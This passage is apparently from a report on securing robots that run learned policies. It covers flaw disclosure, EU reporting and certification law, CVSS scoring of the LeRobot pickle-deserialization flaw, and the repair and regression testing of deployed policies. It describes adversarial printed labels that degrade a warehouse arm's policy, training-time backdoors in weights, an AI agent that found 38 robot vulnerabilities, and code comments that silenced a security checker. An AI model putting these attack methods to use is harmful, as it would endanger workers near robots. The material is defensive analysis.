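A central body would need funding, and its collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would make it a target. Sharing a report with many developers also makes a leak more likely. The Go2 report leaked even though the finders had sent it to only one company. Sending descriptions first, and working patterns only to developers who need them for a repair, would reduce the damage from a leak. Sharing reports does not fix the flaws, but a developer who knows about one can at least stop advising customers to run the robot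 beside people.

For the warehouse arm, the team would have to write to several parties. The company that installed the cell can adjust the position limits, the supplier of the site's policy can retrain it, and the developer of the public base model can warn other users. The team should send all of them the same identifier for the weights, or they may not realise they are dealing with the same flaw.

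### When AI finds the flaws

The existing procedure also has to handle more reports. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They gave it only the product names and supervised it, stepping in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers. It helped them find 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. Through the lawnmower they could see 267 connected machines and could have sent commands to any of them.

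The work took about seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. That is a large saving, but 33 hours is far less than the "months" of specialised research mentioned in the paper's abstract. The comparison also wasn't controlled. Separate human testers examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. Two of the exoskeleton's flaws were identified by reading its code, without a working test.

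The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI agent and sells robot security, so they have a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure and that AI finds the flaws quickly. So does a co-author's firm, IOActive, which describes the project in *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) and sells such assessments. This doesn't make the findings false, and many of the flaws were basic, such as robots accepting commands from any Bluetooth device in range.

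Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three manufacturers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". In IOActive's 2017 study of robots, four of six vendors responded, and two promised repairs they never made.

The team decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws, arguing that the numbers mainly serve as credentials for researchers and don't lead to repairs. The cases above partly support this. Unitree's cloud fix followed private contact, while the Vision 60's flaws had numbers but no listed solution. But owners can't look up an unnumbered flaw or match it against an inventory of their machines. If the manufacturer refuses to reply, a public number may be the only warning owners get.

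At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, participants described more work at every stage, from sorting reports to making repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that specialists disagree about how daunting the volume is. One response is a six-month trial that lets the companies with the most advanced AI models issue CVE numbers for flaws their models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, a check by a person and notice to the supplier before publication. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company may issue the number and publish the record after 72 hours, unless another CNA has already done so. An AI company should use that permission sparingly when a robot's firmware takes weeks to repair, since attackers can learn where to look from even a short record.

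### Reporting duties in the European Union

In the European Union, some reports are now a legal duty. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes most modern robots. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but Article 14 sets an earlier date, 11 September 2026, for reporting. These duties also extend to products that were already on the market. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event:

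| Deadline | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Early warning | Early warning |
| Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Details of the product, the flaw and any measures taken | Details and a first assessment |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour report |

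The manufacturer sends these reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The Act exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to report a flaw when it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's discovery alone doesn't meet this condition. Laflamme's tests on his own robots wouldn't have met it, nor would a patch experiment in a laboratory. A manufacturer can therefore know about a serious weakness for months without having to report it.

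The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition might cover a policy attack even if the attack couldn't get a CVE number. If somebody put labels optimised to make a robot miss its picks on a warehouse's boxes, the robot's manufacturer might have 24 hours to send a warning. But it would first need evidence that the labels had caused the missed picks, which is another reason for a site to keep its camera images and a record of the model's weights.

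From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. Developers of base models could then receive warnings from manufacturers whose robots use their weights, but this is uncertain because the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of learned weights may not count as code.

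## Scoring a flaw and fixing a deployed policy

A company that receives a flaw report has to decide how urgent the flaw is. Most of the software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. CVSS works for flaws in the software around a policy, although the published score may not account for the harm the robot could do to people. It works badly for flaws in the policy itself.

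### How CVSS builds a score

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, published version 4.0 of CVSS in 2023. An assessor begins by choosing eleven base values. Five describe how easy the attack is:

- **Attack vector:** whether the attacker works over a network, from a nearby network, on the machine itself or by physical contact.
- **Attack complexity:** whether the attacker has to get past a defence.
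- **Attack requirements:** whether the attack works only under particular conditions.
- **Privileges required:** whether the attacker needs an account.
- **User interaction:** whether somebody else has to do something.

The other six describe the damage. The assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning anything else that is harmed. The list of all these values is the vector.

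CVSS sorts vectors into 270 classes, each with a score based on experts' comparisons, and uses a formula to make small adjustments within each class. An operator can add environmental values to adapt the score to a particular site. Supplemental values give further information but don't change the score.

### The LeRobot flaw

LeRobot is an open-source robot learning library from Hugging Face. It can run a large policy on a server while a client program next to the robot sends images and receives actions. According to the CVE Program's record for CVE-2026-25874, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), both programs read incoming messages in Python's pickle format. A pickle message can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the message. The connection had no login or encryption, so anyone who could reach either program over the network could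 run code on its computer.

The vector has the most severe value for all five attack fields and all three kinds of damage to the vulnerable system, which produces a critical score of 9.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8 under the older CVSS version 3.

However, the vector records no effect on subsequent systems. This is hard to reconcile with LeRobot's purpose, which is to control robots, and The Hacker News (2026) lists effects on connected robots and risks to physical safety among the possible consequences. CVSS scores should reflect the reasonable worst case across installations, which for robot software surely includes a connected robot. VulnCheck, which issued the number, may have reasoned that many people run LeRobot with only a simulator.

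CVSS 4.0 has two optional ways to record danger to people. The supplemental safety value is "present" if the flaw could cause major injuries or worse. Alternatively, an operator can set the environmental value for subsequent integrity or availability to "safety", which does change the score. The CVSS formula gives these results for the LeRobot flaw:

| How the assessor records harm through the robot | Score |
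|---|---|
| Not at all, as published | 9.3 |
| Supplemental safety value "present" | 9.3 |
| High loss of integrity and availability in subsequent systems | 9.9 |
| Environmental value "safety" for subsequent integrity | 10.0 |

The difference hardly matters here because the flaw was already critical, but it matters much more for a flaw that looks minor. A flaw that lets anyone on the network change a single setting scores 6.9. If that setting is the arm's speed limit and people work nearby, the environmental safety value raises the score to about 9.

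The robot security company Alias Robotics proposed a separate Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which considers robot safety and the downstream implications of a flaw. RVSS assessors have to consider safety, while CVSS assessors can leave the safety values blank, as VulnCheck did. But security tools mostly read CVSS scores, so if a manufacturer published only RVSS scores, customers would find it harder to compare a flaw in the robot with one in its operating system. Filling in the CVSS safety values is probably more practical.

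Neither system's severity score measures how likely an attack is. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* lists an estimated probability of 0.002 that the LeRobot flaw will be exploited in the following 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the CVE record that a demonstration attack was public and that attackers could automate it. The low estimate is reassuring for a laboratory with a closed network but less so for a company whose policy server is reachable from the internet.

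### Whether version 0.6.0 fixed it

The dates below come from the CVE record, The Hacker News and later release information:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A researcher known as "chenpinji" reports the flaw |
| January 2026 | The LeRobot team acknowledges the risk and says that part of the code needs an almost complete rewrite |
| 6 February | VulnCheck reserves the CVE number |
| 27 February | The flaw becomes public, according to the CVE record |
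| 23 April | VulnCheck publishes the record and credits Valentin Lobstein, who found the flaw independently |
| Late April | The flaw is still open, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0 |
| 7 July | Version 0.6.0 comes out |
| 5 November | Version 0.7.0 comes out |

No public source confirms that version 0.6.0 contained the fix. Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), covers new models, benchmarks and tools but doesn't mention the flaw. *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, was updated nine days after the release and still listed no fixed version.

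Both records give 0.5.1 as the last affected version, but this doesn't establish that 0.6.0 is safe. The change history at NVD (2026) shows that VulnCheck added "through 0.5.1" on 23 April, more than two months before 0.6.0 existed. An operator should check whether the installed server still loads pickle messages from the network and treat it as vulnerable until that is clear.

Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, told users that security had not been a strong focus because people mainly used the software for research and prototypes. That explains the slow repair, but companies had already begun to build on it. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot maker Trossen Robotics, recommends the same server and client for slow VLAs.

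### Scoring a printed patch

Now suppose that a printed label halves a policy's task success, from 96% to 48%. An assessor who tries to give this a CVSS score soon runs into trouble:

| Field | Closest value | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Physical | Badly: the attacker never touches the robot and may post the box from another country |
| Attack complexity | Low or high | Badly: the field concerns defences, not weeks of optimisation |
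| Attack requirements | Present | Well: the light, camera and model all have to suit the label |
| Privileges required | None | Well |
| User interaction | Passive | Well: a worker puts the box in the cell as usual |
| Confidentiality | None | Well |
| Integrity | None, low or high | Badly: the output is wrong, but no stored data has changed |
| Availability | Low or high | Badly: the arm runs all day but half its work fails |
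| Subsequent systems | Anything from none to "safety" | Depends on who stands near the arm |

Two competent assessors could publish very different scores for the same label, depending on this choice. Suppose an assessor treats the sender of the box as a network attacker, gives the other attack fields their most severe values and records only a loss of availability. The score is 6.9 if the loss is low and 8.7 if it is high. Choosing "physical" instead would lower both scores considerably.

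CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works. A label that cuts task success from 96% to 90% could get the same "low" rating as one that cuts it to 48%. For a flaw in a policy, a score is less useful than the measured rates of task success and dangerous movements, both with an ordinary label and with the harmful one. The company can rank its repairs by the harm it expects.

### From the report to a temporary limit

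Responders first reproduce the failure, using the weights, camera set-up and controls from the report. One message to a test server on an isolated network is enough to reproduce the LeRobot flaw, but a policy failure that occurs in one rollout out of twenty takes dozens of attempts.

The team then estimates the exposure by finding every robot that has the flaw. The search covers the company's own machines, other products that use the same software, and policies trained from the same base model. A single flaw can affect many robot models. One entry in Alias Robotics' *Issues*, about insecure operating system settings in robots from the manufacturer MiR, lists at least eight.

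For a harmful label, a rough estimate of the number of dangerous movements per day is

$$E = N\,b\,q\,p,$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $b$ the boxes each handles per day, $q$ the share of boxes with the label and $p$ the chance that such a box causes the movement. With 40 arms, 1,000 boxes a day, one labelled box in 10,000 and $p = 5\%$, the result is 0.2, or one dangerous movement every five days. But $q$ depends on the attacker. Someone who labels every box that goes to one arm would cause about 50 such movements a day there.

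Until the permanent repair is ready, the operator should restrict how the robot operates. Halving the arm's speed halves the distance it covers during any delay and cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. The operator can also suspend risky tasks, such as unpacking boxes from unknown senders, or allow the arm to run only behind a fence. For LeRobot, the equivalent step is to cut off the server's network access. The examples in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* use an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. If the server has to run on another machine, the two machines should at least communicate over a closed network.

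Each limit needs its own test. Lowering the arm's speed, for example, can change how the policy behaves, and a box may arrive before the slower arm has cleared the last one.

### Choosing the repair

The choice of fix depends on where the flaw is. A missing login needs a software patch. An input defence suits a flaw whose harmful inputs can be kept from the policy, for example by covering labels or accepting only validated commands. Retraining is necessary if the policy has to handle such inputs itself, but it takes longest and can change the policy's behaviour beyond the cases where it failed.

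Even a software patch can force a site to replace its robot policy. LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA VLA, with N1.7. Hugging Face told anyone who still needed N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which has the pickle flaw. A site with an N1.5 policy therefore has to move to a new model and test it from scratch, repair the old software itself, or isolate the old server.

A very small change to the weights may sometimes replace retraining. Le Fil Robotique's *Les LLM peuvent-ils déboguer des robots en modifiant leurs poids ?* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra repaired π0.5's handling of reworded instructions. GPT-6 Astra could read the weights and test its changes in a simulator a limited number of times. It edited 65 rows of the table that π0.5 uses to turn pieces of words into numbers, without gradient training or new demonstrations.

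All three independent attempts improved the policy. In the best one, success on 765 held-out instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. Random edits of the same size did not help. The edit could affect only the 335 instructions that contained one of the changed word pieces, where success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. Results for the other 430 did not change. This is an advantage over retraining, because the team knows in advance which instructions to test for side effects. The method would be harder to apply to a printed patch, because no short list of table rows corresponds to its pattern.

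### Regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The π0.5 repair is a good example because Le Fil Robotique reports how many individual episodes changed, not only the averages. The figures imply this breakdown:

| | Success after the repair | Failure after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Success before** | 656 | 4 |
| **Failure before** | 48 | 57 |

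The average shows a gain of 44 episodes and hides the four that the repair broke. If the repair made no difference overall, each of the 52 changed episodes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would then be

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{52}{k}\,2^{-52} \approx 1.3\times10^{-10}.$$

The improvement is therefore not due to chance, but whether the four new failures are acceptable depends on their severity. The repair is worthwhile if the arm now drops a cup in those episodes, but the team shouldn't release it if the arm now strikes somebody's hand.

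Such a comparison works only if each pair of episodes starts identically and uses the same random seed. A commenter in the forum discussion *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK* notes that some policies sample their actions, so two runs of the same version can differ. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on every instruction and the team runs it twice without fixing the seed. The first run succeeds and the second fails in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the pairs. Over 765 instructions, that gives about 69 apparent regressions in a policy that hasn't changed. On real robots, a seed can't control friction or light, so the team has to repeat each case and compare success rates.

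Here is how a harmful side effect might look for the warehouse arm after retraining against a label, with invented results from 300 rollouts per row:

| Test | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boxes | 95% | 95% |
| Boxes with the harmful label | 48% | 90% |
| Boxes with damp patches | 88% | 69% |
| Second attempt after an empty grasp | 80% | 79% |
| Average | 78% | 83% |

The average rises by 5 points and the original failure is nearly gone, but the arm now handles damp boxes much worse than before. Perhaps it learned to ignore dark shapes on cardboard, which also show where a damp box is soft. The team could add demonstrations with damp boxes and train again. Goel and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they retrained a policy on an altered plug and it got worse with the ordinary one.

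The test set should contain the site's normal tasks, every failure it has ever confirmed and every old attack, along with a new search against the new weights. Public benchmarks can supplement these. A single command in LeRobot 0.6.0 runs nine families of benchmarks, including LIBERO-Plus. A long list also produces false alarms. If each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of flagging a drop that isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm is

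$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%,$$

so the team should repeat any flagged test with new rollouts before it rejects a repair.

Software needs the same treatment. GCVE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025) records a LeRobot network flaw that predates CVE-2026-25874 and affects a different component, the ZeroMQ socket handler. According to The Hacker News, Lobstein also found comments in the LeRobot code that made a security checker skip the unsafe loading function. A simple regression test would reject any release in which someone had turned off the checker for code that reads from the network.

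### Releasing the repair

The new version should first run on one robot, then on a small group, and only then everywhere. The rarer the new failure the team wants to catch, the longer each stage has to last. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 box in 1,000, one arm has to work for about three days. For a failure that affects 1 box in 100,000, ten arms need a month. The temporary limits should stay in place during the early stages so that a faulty repair doesn't run at full speed around the public, and the team should lift them one robot at a time.

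LeRobot 0.6.0 can record continuously or save the last few seconds when an operator presses a key. The operator can also take over with a second arm, correct the movement and hand control back, and the software marks the correction in the data. Each correction is a possible regression and a new demonstration for the next round of training.

The team also needs a tested way to restore the old version, including its weights, software and calibration files. Rolling back also brings back the old flaw, so the team has to reinstate the temporary limits at the same time. For example, a site that went from LeRobot 0.6.0 back to 0.5.1 would have to isolate its policy server again.

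Finally, the team should ask the person who reported the flaw to test the fix, ideally before it reaches all customers. The reporter knows the attack well and may notice that a small variation still works. For a policy, that means sending the reporter the new failure rates or giving them access to the policy so they can optimise a new label. The company should then add the fixed version to the public record. LeRobot's records show how much uncertainty leaving it out can cause.

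### How many robot flaws get fixed

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, with help from VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records |
|---|---|
| Assessed records | 1,134 |
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 (79.1%) |
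| Attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 (0.7%) |
| Robot-specific records | 255 |
| Robot-specific records with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 (49.8%) |
| Robot-specific records with possible serious physical effects | 81 of 255 (31.8%) |

For AI software, the share with confirmed evidence of a fix is 90%. The figure of 81 is the community's judgement of what could happen, not a count of injuries or demonstrated attacks.

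The gap between 50% and 90% probably exaggerates how much worse robot makers are at repairs. An open-source AI project publishes its code changes, so anyone can confirm a fix, but a robot maker may send new firmware to its customers without telling anyone else. Public listings can also lag behind a fix, as with the Unitree G1. The true share of repaired robot flaws could therefore be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The age of the records also matters, because a flaw published in November has had little time to be fixed.

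An earlier collection has existed since 2019. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced it as a list anyone could contribute to, with a 90-day disclosure deadline for new vulnerabilities. Entries are labeled by robot, manufacturer and severity, and many date from 2020.

Participants in a forum discussion, also called *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, disagreed about whether robots needed their own database. A supporter argued that a CVE entry contains no information about risk, impact or repair, and that robots needed a suitable severity measure. Another participant, Joe, answered that the existing databases had few robot flaws only because people hadn't submitted them. He preferred to use the established tools and had helped to open three CVE entries for robot software that year. Both had a point. CVE records can now include scores and affected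 versions, as the LeRobot record does, but that record's blank safety values show that information about robots is still easy to leave out.

Neither database is a random sample of robot flaws. Researchers test robots they can afford or borrow, and they tend to look where their tools work, mostly on networks. This may be one reason so few of the recorded flaws require physical access to the robot. Companies that sell robot security have an interest in long lists of flaws, and they helped build both databases. Many known flaws are also missing from the CVE system. The 38 that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues left without CVE numbers equal about 15% of the robot-specific records in the new database.

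Attacks on policies are probably the largest gap in the databases, since they rarely qualify for a CVE number. A buyer can look up a particular robot and see how its maker has responded to past reports. But if a robot has no entries, it may be secure, or nobody may have tested it.

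## Certification of robots that run learned policies

In the European Union, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot arm usually does its own check that the arm meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The law requires an outside body to examine the arm only in certain cases, and using a neural network to choose the arm's movements isn't normally one of them. A CE mark therefore doesn't show that anyone independent has tested the learned policy.

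The law requires an assessment of the machine and of its cybersecurity. A customer or insurer can also ask for a structured safety argument or a measured failure rate.

| Approach | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | What adversarial testing contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine safety rules | Hazards, guards, stopping, control system | Manufacturer, or an outside body in listed cases | Dangerous movements that the risk assessment would otherwise miss |
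| Cybersecurity rules | Connections, software, updates, logs | Mostly the manufacturer | Evidence of whether an intruder can change the policy or its limits |
| Safety argument | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Ideally someone independent of the developers | Counterexamples to particular claims |
| Performance claim | Failure rate under stated conditions | Test laboratory or customer | Worst cases, reported separately from the average |

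### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't cover machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, machines built for the military or police, or household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment law.

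Manufacturers have to identify a machine's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate the severity and probability of harm. Test results help with this. If a red team finds that a robot's gripper crosses into the workers' side in 11 of 40 rollouts with the table raised and a lamp off, the manufacturer has a hazard to list and a first estimate of its probability under those conditions.

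The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The wording does not limit these attempts to computer networks, so it may well cover an attack that uses a printed label. Researchers have published patch attacks for several years, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such a label was unforeseeable. A label that only makes the arm miss boxes might not create a hazardous situation, but one that makes it drop them could, because the Regulation also requires that the machine not drop anything it holds.

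The category of the product determines who does the assessment:

| Category | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the Regulation's list | The warehouse arm with conventional safety functions | By the manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | A floor scanner that detects people | By the manufacturer if it follows harmonised standards that cover every requirement, otherwise by a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | A safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | Always by a notified body |

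A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has recognised by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that always need outside assessment. Two of them cover machine learning used for safety functions, either in safety components sold separately or built into a machine.

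The Commission can add categories. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Robots with learned policies would probably meet the further condition already. A serious inherent risk is harder to show without accident data, and the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe national accident records as inconsistent and lacking detail. If operators record dangerous movements as ordinary breakdowns, the Commission will have little evidence of that risk.

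### What counts as self-evolving

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", although whether a learned safety function needs assessment by a notified body depends on the term. Developers usually train a network, freeze its weights and then install it, so it doesn't change while the robot works. The term could be read as excluding such a network. The text partly supports this reading, since it mentions a machine's "learning phase" and hazards from its intended evolution after sale.

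Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broader reading that considers what the system can do as well as when it learns. This could bring frozen networks into Part A. Intertek would gain work from this reading, but there is also a good safety argument for it, because a frozen person detector can miss a worker in an unusual coat just as easily as one that keeps learning.

According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against tampering. The editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, and the guide won't be legally binding even when finished. A manufacturer that plans to sell a learned person detector in early 2027 should therefore ask a notified body for its view well before launch.

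Several industry associations asked for more time in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). According to ETUC, the European trade union confederation, they wanted to delay outside assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after the guide's chapter on the topic was settled. The chapter was still open in November 2026, so the delay would have lasted until late 2028 at the earliest. ETUC opposed any delay, and the EU's July 2026 amendments don't include one.

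The warehouse arm avoids this problem because its policy performs no safety function. The scanner and the controller's limits protect the workers, and neither uses machine learning. If the site replaced the scanner with a neural network that detects people in camera images, the dispute would become important.

Robots that count as self-evolving must meet extra requirements. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, allow correction at all times, and keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. Where relevant, they must also communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. Most VLAs would need a second component to explain their movements, and the explanation might be wrong.

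### How the Digital Omnibus divides the law

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires a third party to assess that product. Until July 2026, manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI were eventually going to have to comply with both these requirements and the Machinery Regulation.

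The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ended this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, mainly the one that classifies systems as high-risk. The European Commission will instead add technical requirements for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

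These are the main dates after the change:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most product requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A |
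| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions for about a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply. Once they do, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until equivalent machinery standards exist.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* states that, in principle, a machine manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year. It also complains that medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the medical device rules. This could affect a robot that dispenses medicine if its intended purpose makes it a medical device.

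The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system used solely for automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy controlling a robot that swings 20-kilogram boxes past people would probably qualify on that basis. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower and covers only components that are designed or intended to perform a safety function and are sold separately.

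The warehouse arm's policy may be a safety component under the AI Act because a failure could hurt someone. But since no third party has to assess the arm, the policy isn't high-risk, and the new AI requirements will probably not apply to it. The manufacturer must still address the policy's dangers in its general risk assessment, but nobody outside the company has to check that assessment.

### Assessing cybersecurity

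Under the Machinery Regulation's section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a robot must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or deliberate changes. The robot must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention. Records of uploaded safety software must cover the previous five years.

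A policy's weights may be critical data in this sense, depending on what keeps the arm safe. If the arm is safe only because the policy avoids people, the weights clearly are critical. If a separate controller keeps the arm safe whatever the policy does, the manufacturer can argue that only the controller's software and settings need this protection. Leaving the weights unprotected would still be unwise, because an intruder who replaced them could damage goods or exploit a gap in the controller's limits.

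EN 50742 is meant to show manufacturers how to comply. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft was out for a vote. Under the draft, the manufacturer identifies the critical parts, considers who could attack them and how, and gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. A fully isolated machine may need only level 0. Measures include signed software, secure updates and readable logs. Companies that already follow IEC 62443, the established series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, can use that instead.

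According to BSI, the British standards body, EN 50742 covers a machine's interfaces to external services but not the services themselves. This leaves a significant gap for a robot whose policy runs in the cloud, because an assessor would examine the connection but not the server that computes the robot's movements. A test team can partly compensate by taking control of a copy of the server, sending the robot the most dangerous commands the team can find, and checking that the robot's own controller stops them.

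A software signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not reveal a backdoor planted during training. A manufacturer unaware of the backdoor will sign the weights anyway.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties already apply, will require a separate conformity assessment from December 2027. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but stricter procedures apply to products listed as "important" or "critical", such as firewalls. Ordinary industrial robots aren't on those lists, so the manufacturer of a typical robot may end up doing both cybersecurity assessments itself. Penetration tests are especially valuable then because they can reveal what the design team overlooked.

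The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules start almost eleven months before those of the Cyber Resilience Act. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to align the dates, because manufacturers would otherwise have to do compliance work twice and had no finished standard to follow. The complaint about the late standard is fair, but the law has been public since 2023, and postponing the rules would leave workers beside connected machines without the new protection for longer. The Commission told its expert group in April that it foresaw no delay.

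### Standards for industrial, balancing and service robots

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, to the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that list on 20 January 2027, when the old Directive ends, so EU recognition of the 2025 edition under this list lasts only four and a half months.

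After that, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if it is recognised under the new Regulation. In April, the Commission and the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 existing standards for this purpose. The Commission said it would add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A robot maker should therefore check the new list, including any restriction on the entry, before relying on ISO 10218 in a declaration from 2027 onward.

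An assessor can test the safety functions in ISO 10218 without knowing how the policy chooses the robot's movements. This makes the standard usable for robots with learned policies, but it also lets a robot comply even if its policy regularly picks up the wrong object.

A conventional arm usually becomes safe when it loses power, but a humanoid that has to balance actively may fall on somebody. An attacker can therefore aim to trigger a safe stop. For example, a printed pattern could make the protective system stop the motors while the robot is on a staircase, and the fall could injure someone. Testers should therefore trigger stops while the robot is walking, lifting and turning, not only when it stands still. The ISO 25785-1 project, which was still at the drafting stage in 2025, addresses industrial robots that need active balance. An IEEE study group on humanoids also recommended in 2025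 that standards bodies work on classification, stability and interaction with people.

UL 3300 is an American standard for service, education and entertainment robots, including those in homes and public places. It mainly deals with the hazards of the complete product. People who use these robots are often untrained and may include children, so limits that are adequate for warehouse staff may be too high for them.

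### Building a safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, is meant to explain why a particular robot is safe in a particular place, which compliance with a standard doesn't do. It starts with a claim such as "this arm will not injure a worker in this cell", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of this argument that concerns a machine-learning component. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which would look roughly like this for the warehouse arm:

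1. **Scope.** The team describes what the policy does, where it works and which hazards depend on it.
2. **Safety requirements.** It turns those hazards into measurable requirements, such as a maximum gripper speed close to the edge of the box.
3. **Data.** It shows that the training and test data cover the relevant conditions, such as damp boxes and dark mornings.
4. **Learning.** It records how it trained the model and why it chose that design.
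5. **Verification.** It tests the finished model against the requirements with data that the developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** It shows that the requirements still hold once the model is part of the robot, and monitors the assumptions, such as the position of the camera.

Each stage produces evidence and a short argument for why that evidence is sufficient. If verification fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage. Adversarial tests belong mainly in verification, but a failure often exposes a problem in another stage. If an arm crushes damp cardboard, for instance, the data may have a gap or a requirement may be missing.

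AMLAS suits a person detector better than a robot policy. A team can test a detector on a separate set of labelled images, but verifying a policy takes complete rollouts. The safety argument also has to cover the scanner, the controller and the people in the cell, which all lie outside the learned component.

A simplified argument for the warehouse arm could contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
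|---|---|---|
| The arm can't reach the workers' side | Position limit in the controller; attempts to command the arm past it | Proof that no fault or setting affects both the policy and the limit |
| Contact on the permitted side stays below the force limit | Measurements with the dummy at full speed, with ordinary and harmful labels | Injuries from sharp objects in the gripper |
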